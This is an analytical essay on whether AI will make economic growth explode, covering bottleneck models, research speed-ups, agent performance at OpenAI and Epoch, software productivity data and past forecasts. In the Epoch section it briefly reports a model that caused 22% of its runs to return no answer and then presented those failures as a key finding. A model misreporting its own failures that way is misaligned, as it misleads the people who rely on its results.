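Suppose AI makes part of the economy infinitely productive and nothing else changes. If that part accounts for a share s of GDP, the economy grows by a factor of

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The table shows the results of applying the formula to software, to all cognitive work, and to 95% of the economy. For cognitive work, Jones and Tonetti take labour's two-thirds share of GDP and assume that AI automates half of it.

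| Part made infinitely productive | Share of GDP | Size of economy at σ = 0.3 (before = 1) | At σ = 0.5 | At σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 1.19 | 1.50 | 3.38 |
| All but a twentieth of the economy | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Free and unlimited software would therefore add about 1% to GDP at Jones and Tonetti's preferred value of σ, and 2% at σ = 0.5. Unlimited cognitive work would add about 19%, a figure Conversable Economist takes from Charles Jones's published essay (the figure in Jones and Tonetti's paper is 18%). That is about nine years of ordinary growth in income per person. The gain would rise to 50% at σ = 0.5 and 238% at σ = 0.75, so a modest error in σ would change the conclusion.

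The 19% is also a short-run figure, because the formula assumes that the rest of the economy stays the same and that office workers who lose their jobs do no other work. If they all moved into the remaining work and did it as well as the people already there, the gain would be about 48%, by a rough calculation with the same σ. If investors also doubled the machinery used in that work, output would reach about 2.4 times its original level. Both changes would take years, and not every programmer can become a nurse or an electrician. But over 25 or 50 years, many people would retrain, and new workers would choose different jobs.

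The formula also leaves out research. AI that did all cognitive work would presumably help invent better robots, which could then take over some of the tasks that limited output.

### Two simulations

Jones and Tonetti's larger model includes research and combines weak links with a feedback loop. New ideas make machines better, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. The extra output then funds more research.

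To set the speed of this loop, they estimated how fast machines had taken over work in the past. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in several industries and estimate what share machines did in each decade. For US private business as a whole, the estimated share done by machines rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, which means machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

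In the model, moving a task from a person to a machine does not raise productivity at first, because a firm switches as soon as the machine costs the same as the person. Productivity rises afterwards because machines keep improving much faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if no more tasks had moved to machines after 1950, US business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth since then, even with today's machines doing the tasks that were already automated.

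They simulated two futures. In one, AI continues the historical pattern of US business. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in the computer industry.

| | AI continues past patterns | The whole economy improves as computing did |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Remaining human tasks that machines take over each year at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
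| Growth in income per person | 2.5% by 2075 | above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above trend in 2060 | infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

Charles Jones's slides from May 2026 give the same general picture with slightly faster versions of the simulations. Income is 15% above trend in 2060 in the first, and growth is 13% by 2040 in the second.

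The two simulations differ so much because the speed of automation determines how strong the feedback loop is. Jones and Tonetti measure its strength with a number, Φ. Growth eventually settles at a constant rate if Φ is below 1 and explodes if it is above 1. Approximately,

Φ = (0.5% + x/(1−σ)) ÷ 3%

Here x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5% is the assumed yearly improvement in people's own productivity, and 3% is the initial growth rate of total output. With σ at 0.3, the historical x of 1.7% gives a Φ of about 1, or 0.95 in the full model. The computer industry's x of 4% gives a Φ of about 2. Even with the historical x, growth eventually reaches 19% a year, but so gradually that people would notice little change before 2075.

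A Φ of 0.95 is very close to the threshold, and the measurements behind it are rough. If machines took over tasks at only half the rate ChatGPT estimated, the minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The first simulation is therefore much less certain than the 13% forecast suggests. Still, it shows that a feedback loop in research can coexist with nearly ordinary growth for decades.

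The dates in the second simulation are probably too early. It starts with growth of 4.2% around 2020, roughly twice the usual rate for income per person, and the US economy has grown more slowly than that on average since then. If machines began to improve at the computer industry's rate today, the growth explosion would come some years after 2060, though possibly before 2075.

Jones and Tonetti also varied the share of tasks that machines can never do. If AI continues past patterns, the share makes no visible difference for about 75 years, because people still do many other tasks that machines have yet to take over. In the faster simulation, it matters by mid-century. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people themselves improve.

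### Whether automation could outrun the bottlenecks

Weak links slow growth only while people are doing them. Jones and Tonetti's model has a simple equation for how quickly growth responds when machines take over more of them. If capital's share of income stays constant,

growth in income per person ≈ b + x/(1−σ)

where b covers other sources of productivity growth. Their estimate of b for US business since 1950 is about −0.1% a year, so nearly all the growth comes from the second term. With x at 1.7% and σ at 0.3, the equation gives 2.3% a year.

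By the same equation, growth of 10% requires machines to take over about 7% of the remaining human tasks each year, and growth of 30% requires about 20%. This holds even if tasks can't substitute for one another at all. When machines take over half of the work that people still do, twice as many workers are available for each remaining task, so output can double. The equation helps explain why Davidson, Halperin and colleagues found that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

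Automating a fifth of the remaining tasks every year for a decade would reduce the share that people do from 19% to about 2%. Workers would have to change jobs faster than at any time in the data. Companies would also have to build machines as fast as output grew, or a shortage of machines would hold back growth instead. So fast automation can in principle keep the tasks left to humans from limiting growth, but it would still face delays in building robots and factories.

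Economists and AI optimists disagree mainly about x. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) objects that Jones and Tonetti base their model on more than 40 years of data, while the optimists think the last three to five years have changed the pattern. Someone who already thinks AI differs from earlier machines has little reason to be persuaded by a model that assumes it doesn't. The computing simulation answers part of this objection, but its speed is also based on an earlier technology.

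Coey also points out that the model has a single stock of ideas that improves every task in a fixed pattern, whereas companies would work hardest on whatever was holding them back, since solving that would be worth the most. This is a good objection. When cooking is nearly free and serving takes 91% of the costs, inventors will try to automate serving. But a strong incentive doesn't guarantee that they will succeed. Jones mentions that people still thread the wiring through car bodies by hand, although carmakers have had reason to automate this for decades.

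Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose number grows with investment, to the model. They would directly relieve the shortage of human labour. Mathematically, they resemble the machines that Jones and Tonetti already include, which can completely replace people in a given task. The important difference is that digital workers might be good at tasks where earlier machines were useless, which again means a higher x.

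The blog Bayesian Investor goes further and predicts that general-purpose robots will match a typical human worker around 2030 and that growth will reach at least 30% by 2040. On this view, σ stops mattering once no weak link depends on human labour. The reasoning is sound, but the 2030 date is doubtful because the evidence comes largely from rapid progress on software tasks, and the blog assumes that physical tasks will follow the same pattern. The limits of current robot hands and the slow spread of delivery robots suggest a longer wait. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* adds the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after the US defence research agency DARPA held a driverless race in 2005.

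People can also redesign tasks or drop them. A restaurant that can't automate its waiters' work can become self-service, and a film company that streams its films no longer needs anyone to deliver discs. Jones and Tonetti allow for new ways to do an old task, such as replacing an ox and plough with a GPS-guided tractor. But they include only tasks that people did in 1950 and that are still needed today. Because their data leave out work that disappeared, they may overstate how rigid production is. However, new technology also creates essential tasks, such as protecting computers from attack.

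Some tasks may not be necessary for growth. Jones and Tonetti think people might still be comforting patients with dementia and running kindergartens several decades from now. Bayesian Investor replies that an expanding system of robots and factories wouldn't need either. That is true of industrial output, but parents will still pay for kindergartens, and as factory goods get cheaper, such services will make up more of GDP.

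Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, argues in Kellogg Insight's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks* that automation never takes over everything, and that people can find well-paid work in the bottlenecks it leaves. He bases this on the history of innovation, which is weak evidence about AI that can learn new jobs in general, because no earlier machine could do that.

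Charles Jones is the economist best known for the argument about weak links, but in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* he still calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate. He told an interviewer from Stanford's business school (McDowell 2026) that he doubts this will happen in three or five years but sees no reason why growth couldn't be significantly faster within 25. He disagrees with people like Bayesian Investor mainly about how long the last tasks will take to automate.

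### Bottlenecks inside research

Most arguments for explosive growth rely on AI to speed up research, but research has weak links of its own. Benjamin Jones (2025) models them in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* to work out how much faster science would go if thinking were nearly free, a question Dario Amodei framed as the "marginal returns to intelligence".

In his model, a research team with a fixed budget combines many tasks, and σ measures how well they substitute for one another. If AI becomes infinitely good at tasks that take up a share s of the budget, the speed of progress rises by a factor of

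(1/(1−s))^(1/(1−σ))

The exponent is larger than in Jones and Tonetti's formula because the team can move the money it saves to the remaining tasks. Equipment, materials and buildings make up about a third of research spending. If σ is 0.5 and machines become infinitely productive at everything in that third, progress becomes 2.25 times as fast. But AI can't replace a particle accelerator or the electricity that runs it. If it improves only half of these non-labour tasks, progress becomes 1.44 times as fast.

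Much larger gains require AI to take over work from human researchers. The table shows the maximum speed-up if σ is 0.5 and the machines are infinitely good at what they do.

| Share of current human research tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| 25% | 4-fold |
| 50% | 9-fold |
| 90% | 225-fold |

Benjamin Jones counts AI as transformative if it brings a tenfold acceleration, since the Industrial Revolution raised growth about 10- to 20-fold. This is possible only if AI takes over roughly half of human research tasks. If AI does 60% of the tasks, machines must also become about 100 times more productive, but if it does 80%, they need to become only about ten times more productive. An AI that did nearly all research tasks could therefore do more to transform research than millions of far more brilliant AIs that could do only a third of them.

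The value of 0.5 has some support. Benjamin Jones cites his earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found that research inputs were hard to substitute in every field, with a typical σ of about 0.5. But that study looked at how human researchers combine with one another, so it can't settle how well AI thinking would substitute for equipment or experiments.

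The effect of AI will differ greatly between fields. Pure mathematics and software design consist almost entirely of thinking, so very capable AI could greatly speed up progress in them, and the recent run of AI proofs fits that expectation. Experiments are a large part of the work in drug development and particle physics, so AI might speed up those fields less. The economy depends on progress in many fields at once, so much faster progress in mathematics could leave growth almost unchanged if energy, construction and medicine moved at their old pace.

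The table also shows only the immediate speed-ups. If each discovery makes the next one harder, as has happened in most of the economy, progress will slow again unless AI keeps improving or research spending keeps rising.

### Trials, energy, laws and tastes

Some limits would remain even if AI could do every task a person can. Erdil and Besiroglu concluded in their 2023 review that explosive growth is plausible once AI can broadly replace human labour. They cautioned against high confidence, partly because nobody knew how strictly governments would regulate AI or how severe the physical bottlenecks would be.

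In medicine, experiments take time that more intelligence can't easily save. Insilico Medicine announced in September 2026 that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that the company found with AI. Phase 3 is the last large test before a company applies for approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. However quickly AI designed the molecule, researchers have to wait to see whether patients improve or have side effects.

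Such a delay matters a lot for 2030 and much less for 2050. Trials of different drugs can run at the same time, so if AI produced ten times as many good candidates, patients could eventually receive new treatments at ten times the rate, provided there were enough volunteers, doctors and money to test them all. Better candidates would help, since fewer trials would fail. A fixed waiting time limits progress more when each experiment depends on the result of the one before.

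Energy and raw materials could be the next limit on growth. Charles Jones said in an interview that land and natural resources, as well as human labour, could limit growth, and Bayesian Investor expects energy to do so after robots can do most work.

How severe this limit is depends on σ. Trammell and Korinek's calculation of 18% growth assumed that natural resources' share of income would stay at 5% however scarce they became, which is equivalent to setting σ at 1. If σ is instead 0.3 and the supply of resources never grows, unlimited amounts of everything else would make the economy only 3.6 times larger, which is 5.3% growth a year if spread over 25 years. If σ is 0.5, the economy could become 20 times larger, or about 13% growth a year over the same period.

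The supply of energy can grow, though, because people capture only a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The more immediate problem is the time it takes to build power plants, electrical grids and chip factories. The number of digital workers can grow only as fast as companies make the chips they run on. AI could speed up construction by improving designs and directing the work, but builders would still need machines and materials on site.

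Governments can also create bottlenecks by law. If a doctor must examine every patient or a licensed engineer must approve every bridge, better AI alone will not remove the constraint. Suppose laws reserve work worth a tenth of GDP for people, and AI makes everything else unlimited. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.3, the economy becomes about 2.7 times larger, which is 4% growth a year over 25 years. If five times as many people then do the reserved work, the economy becomes about 13 times larger, or 11% growth a year. Even strict rules could therefore allow very fast growth if enough people moved into the protected jobs.

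Laws can change, and pressure to change them would increase as they held back more growth. If only one country allowed robots to build and run factories, its economy could pull far ahead, giving its competitors a strong reason to follow. Competition would have less influence over rules for local services such as schools and hospitals, where voters may accept slower growth to keep a person in charge.

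More capable machines would not satisfy a preference for things made or done by people. A robot might play better football than any person, but fans may not want to watch it. Charles Jones thinks people may value art, music and sport partly because other people make them. As spending shifted toward these, GDP growth would increasingly depend on services that people can't perform any faster.

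## What AI has done to research and productivity so far

Growth figures for 2026 can't show which view is right, because both predict fairly ordinary growth at this stage. Economists who expect moderate change think AI will add between a few hundredths of a percentage point and about one point to yearly growth. Many people who expect rapid transformation also expect small effects until AI can do most kinds of work, since the tasks left to people limit output. Even on Sevilla and Edelman's fast path, AI adds only a couple of points to yearly growth by 2030.

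The moderate and rapid views differ more in what they imply about work. If change will be moderate, we would expect AI to speed up many separate tasks, but much of the gain to be lost before it reaches customers, and people to keep doing the parts of research that need judgement. If a rapid transformation is coming, AI would already be taking over whole research tasks at an unusual pace, starting in fields that don't need laboratories. Both patterns could appear together for a few years.

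### Mathematics in 2026

Whether AI can automate intellectual work is easiest to see in mathematics, because a proof needs no factory or clinical trial. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September and released 706 significant results at once in October.

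On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations of Lean specialists ran the proof through several independent checkers and certified it the next day. Thezvi's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines.

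These results count against the idea that AI will only ever handle the routine parts of research. Alpöge worked with Claude for months, but wrote that it "far outpaced me near the finish line". He released the proof before he had mastered the mathematics around it. Narayanan's doubts in July about AI's creativity are harder to maintain now, at least for mathematics.

It is less clear how original the proofs are. OpenAI's October results included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step toward the full hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, found that this proof mostly combined ideas people had already explored. The proof of the full hypothesis looked completely different to him at first glance, but mathematicians will need months to work out what is new in it. They are also checking a 900-page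 proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and had shown to colleagues months earlier. If it is correct, a person reached the same result at about the same time.

Mathematics also has two features that most work lacks. An AI can test a proof repeatedly and establish with certainty whether it is correct, and people had already posed the question, in this case in 1859. Researchers in most other fields have to decide what to ask and then judge an ambiguous answer. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models able to solve the hardest mathematical problems will still struggle to plan a wedding.

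### AI research at OpenAI

Research on AI itself matters most for rapid transformation. OpenAI published measurements of this research in September and November, the second set in *Research acceleration* (2026). From March to October, the share of tasks that OpenAI's agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

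Success depends heavily on the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures for three specific tasks with figures for three broader categories. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports the category figures, which cover August to October.

| Work | Scope | Completed without help |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | specific task | 79% |
| Communication | broad category | 69% |
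| Analysis | broad category | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | broad category | 43% |
| Launching training runs | specific task | 35% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | specific task | 25% |

These estimates come from daily work, so they are more realistic than a benchmark but harder to interpret. For its September report, also part of *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded and to estimate how long a person would have taken. OpenAI excluded cases with uncertain outcomes. In the preceding six months, over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

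Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate. They may have learned which ones agents do well, which would raise the success rate even if the agents had not improved. Or they may have started delegating harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. OpenAI acknowledges that changes in delegation could explain part of the rise, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

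People still supply most of the ideas. OpenAI asked its researchers whether people or AI had come up with the main advances behind two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, pretraining staff (who work on the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said their own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Staff working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long.

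The number of agents at work has grown much faster than their success rate. By October, each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent labour per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. OpenAI does not think its research sped up by nearly that much. In September it warned that the tasks hardest to automate would become the bottleneck and that computing power might limit progress more as other obstacles disappeared. Each researcher was running a record number of experiments, but the company also had far more computing power than the year before, so the increase was not due to agents alone.

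Real research tasks also seem to be harder for AI than test tasks of the same length. In May, METR measured an 80% success rate on software tasks of about three hours, but in October OpenAI's agents succeeded on fewer than half of two-to-four-hour tasks. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while a task inside a company may depend on something a colleague said last week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares company data with well-known forecasts and argues that the gap is widening. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict.

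That is a good reason to distrust dates that forecasters derive from benchmarks alone. But four months is a short period, and the mix of tasks was changing throughout it. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still see fast progress in the skills that AI research requires, though they add that these skills are getting harder to measure. A success rate that doubles in seven months is also rising fast, even if it started lower than the benchmarks implied.

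### Epoch AI's attempt to automate itself

Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work and judged the results as it would judge an employee's (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of research projects. The models had their own workspace and about as much background information as a new employee would get. Each model attempted each task once, without human help.

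In October the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because they may have met the easy requirements. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 designed a cluttered chart despite being given many examples of Epoch's house style, while a human designer made a simple one.

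Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. None of the six met the employee standard, not even GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which top Epoch's index of AI capabilities (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

OpenAI and Epoch measured different things, which helps explain why OpenAI found that agents complete nearly half of tasks and Epoch found that they complete none. A model can meet two-thirds of the requirements on every task without completing a single task, and an employee must then find and fix what is wrong. Epoch's test was also demanding because the models got no comments on a first draft, which most new employees get.

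This kind of threshold could make AI's economic effects arrive suddenly. Going from 65% to 95% of a task's requirements might save an editor some time, but meeting the last few percent would let a firm hand over the whole task. Epoch has already reached that point with basic charts, which it now partly automates. It removed the task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt.

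### From more code to more software

Programmers adopted AI earlier and more heavily than almost anyone else, so software is the best place to see how much of a gain on individual tasks reaches the finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It used records from Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and public traces of AI use to find out when each developer started using each kind of AI tool.

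The researchers compared each of these developers with a similar one in the same calendar week a year earlier. A comparison within the same year could have understated the effect, because some developers who appeared not to use AI might have been using it privately. The researchers matched developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and found that the two groups followed the same trend before adoption. They also ran the same comparison on tools without AI to check that the method didn't produce false effects.

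The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of changes, a pull request is a proposal to add changes to a project, and a release is a version that users can install.

| Stage | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
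| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A 180% rise in commits led to only a 30% rise in releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to weak links, the stages where people still have to review the code and decide what to publish. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort in the next, slightly below the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assumed for the whole economy. With an elasticity of 0.25, Jones and Tonetti's formula implies that making half of a process infinitely productive would raise total output by only about 26%.

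Releases are an imperfect measure, because a developer who writes more code may put more into each one. Demirer and colleagues also looked at the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores and the software site SourceForge. The number of new apps has broadly risen since mid-2025, though hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four, and more of them failed to attract even a modest audience. Either the extra apps are poor or people need time to discover them. The data also leave out software that companies write for themselves, where much of the benefit could be.

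*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests each of them completed per month. The study compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same.

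The company did not reach its target until the tenth month. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and kept rising as they gained experience, doubling after roughly nine months of use. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain, and the added pull requests were larger than before, so developers weren't just splitting up their work. The share of pull requests that the company later reversed did not rise.

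Reviewing all this code became the bottleneck. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and people increasingly approved them without comment. Within months of the announcement, AI was reviewing more pull requests than people were. This supports the weak-link explanation and also shows one way around it, since the company automated part of the reviewing. It is less certain that this was safe. The low rate of reversals shows that few changes failed badly enough for someone to undo them, but it is weak evidence about problems that take years to appear.

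The company was an unusually favourable case because it put no limit on how much AI its developers could use, and He and colleagues treat their results as closer to an upper bound than an average. The gains were concentrated in newer parts of the code and barely present in older ones, so banks and governments that run on decades-old software may benefit less. Still, this firm learned to use AI in months, while factory owners took about 40 years to learn to use electricity.

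### What the national figures show

US productivity figures show no clear break from the past trend so far. Total factor productivity grew 0.8% in 2025, slightly below its average rate since 1987. AI may have raised growth while other factors lowered it, but a very large effect in 2025 seems unlikely. The annual figures don't yet cover the much more capable models of 2026.

AI's effect on software would be hard to see in GDP figures. Software is about 2% of US GDP, so if AI raised the value of all software by 30%, as much as it raised the number of releases, GDP would be about 0.6% larger. Spread over the four years that Demirer and colleagues studied, that would add 0.15 percentage points a year to growth. The latest revision to the annual growth rate for the third quarter of 2026 was much larger, at 0.9 points.

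AI's effect on productivity depends on how many hours people spend using it, and the share of people who have tried it is a poor guide to that. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor cited survey estimates that people used AI for up to 3.5% of working hours. If AI saves 27% of labour costs, as Acemoglu estimates, and labour earns about two-thirds of income, that much use would raise GDP by roughly 0.6% in total. Using AI for 10% of working hours would raise GDP by 1.8%, which could start to show in the productivity figures if the gain came within two or three years.

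Counting the firms that use AI has the same drawback, because a firm where one accountant asks a chatbot for help counts as much as one where AI agents write most of the code. Programmers use AI far more than other workers do. In a 2026 survey cited by He and colleagues, over 70% of developers used it every day.

Use is also becoming more intensive. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* covers the company's business customers from April to November 2026. Weekly requests to its most capable models rose 3.5-fold per active user, while requests to all its models rose 1.4-fold. People in engineering and IT relied on the most capable models more than those in sales and administration. The figures cover only firms that already pay for AI, so they don't measure how far it has spread through the economy.

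Even if productivity growth jumped next year, AI might not be the cause. When demand is strong, a factory may run a second shift on the same machines, and staff may work harder without being paid for more hours. Output per unit of input, or total factor productivity (TFP), then rises although technology has not changed. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a version of TFP that adjusts for how intensively firms use machines and workers, estimated largely from changes in hours per worker. If ordinary TFP growth rose from 0.8% to 1.8% and more intensive use accounted for 0.7 points of the increase, adjusted growth would rise only to 1.1%.

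This adjustment doesn't isolate AI's effect either. Productivity can rise because firms lay off their least productive workers, spending shifts toward more productive industries, or an older technology finally starts to raise output. The figures can also understate AI's effect. A company that spends a year reorganising around AI pays for many hours of work that produce nothing it can sell yet, so its measured productivity may fall before it rises.

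### Data centres and imports

The clearest effect of AI on GDP so far comes from building data centres, and economists disagree about its size. Much of the dispute is about imports. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported chips and servers. Statisticians add $10 billion to investment and subtract $6 billion for the imports, so the project adds $4 billion to GDP.

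AI's contribution to US economic growth is much smaller when the imports used in data centres are subtracted from data-centre spending. Without that adjustment, it looks as though the economy would hardly have grown without AI. The smaller figure may still overstate the contribution, because some of the electricians and money would otherwise have gone into other projects. But it also leaves out a possible boost to consumer spending, since the boom has raised the value of technology shares and people who feel richer spend more.

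Either way, this growth comes from spending on AI and would occur even if the data centres turned out to be useless. It also lasts only while spending keeps rising. If companies spent the same amount next year, GDP would stay at its higher level, but data centres would add nothing to its growth. The boom therefore fits both views. It matters for the argument about feedback loops, though, because the computing power that companies install now determines how many AI researchers they can run later.

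### How fast AI is taking over tasks

The evidence from research and software is more useful than GDP for comparing the two views, because it bears on the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, which Jones and Tonetti call *x*. They estimate that *x* has been 1.7% for US business since 1950. Economic growth of 30% a year would require an *x* of about 20%.

OpenAI's agents failed on 77% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and on 54% in October, a relative drop of 30% in seven months. Their failure rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks fell by a relative 25%. If being able to do a task meant automating it, AI research at OpenAI would already be getting automated faster than explosive growth requires, and far faster than the historical rate of automation.

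An agent that completes 46% of its tasks still needs someone to check all of them, and the figure covers only tasks that researchers chose to delegate. OpenAI is also about as favourable a setting as exists, and agents would have to succeed as often in hospitals, shops and building sites to transform the economy. The figures are therefore strong evidence against assuming that AI will replace human work as slowly as earlier machines did, but weak evidence about how quickly it will do so outside research and software.

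Demirer and colleagues' results also count against the expectation that faster work on separate tasks will turn directly into growth. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, and the lower the elasticity, the more growth depends on automating the last few stages. But their estimate comes from a period when people reviewed most code, and He and colleagues found that AI can take over much of the reviewing within a year.

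The idea that AI is speeding up its own development remains untested. If it were, capabilities would improve faster than the growth in researchers and computing power could explain. OpenAI's computing power, its use of agents and its models' abilities rose together in 2026, so outsiders can't yet separate their effects. None of these studies covers robots, and most of the economy's physical work still depends on people.

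## How earlier forecasts have fared and what financial markets imply

The evidence on AI's effects so far fits both views, so each side also points to the other's mistakes. Ajeya Cotra told 80,000 Hours that people who expect gradual change think someone is always predicting a revolution and is always wrong. They are fond of Hofstadter's law, which says that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. People who expect rapid change, she said, think critics always deny the premise that AI could automate everything, and so forecast the effects of weaker AI.

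Past forecasts give some support both to those who expect AI to transform the economy quickly and to those who expect it to take longer. Forecasters have mostly underestimated what AI would be able to do, but people who predicted quick economic effects have mostly expected them too early.

### Forecasts of what AI can do

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that collected predictions from 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that now have answers. The table shows the probabilities participants gave to results that AI later achieved.

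| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, so a single surprise proves little. Four surprises are stronger evidence, though they aren't independent, because they all came from the same rapid improvement in language models.

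The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with forecasts of 320,000 from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts. Both technologies need expensive plants, which fits the idea that software will advance much faster than factories and robots, but two examples are too few to show that this holds generally.

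The first results from the institute's newer expert panel show the same pattern for AI. Benjamin Todd, a panel member who co-founded 80,000 Hours, compares forecasts with outcomes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, again well above the panel's average, and AI scored 53% by the end of 2025.

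Panellists were closer on how much people would use AI. Most expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, cited by Todd, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one Millennium Prize problem, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. A computer-checked proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

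People who expect rapid transformation have been wrong in both directions. Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need, partly by comparison with the brain, and when developers could afford it. Her forecast centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that most of her assumptions have held up but that the date now looks about twenty years too late. Nobody can score her forecast yet because human-level AI has not arrived.

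*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, predicted faster progress than has occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculate that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. They were grading their own work, though the result they published was unfavourable. At 75% of the predicted pace, three years of forecast progress would take four, a delay that matters greatly for policy in 2027 but has little bearing on the economy of 2050.

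### Forecasts of economic effects

By contrast, several prominent forecasts that machines would replace workers did not come true in the time predicted. Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 2019 Elon Musk promised a million robotaxis by 2020. Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was also wrong, at least on his timetable.

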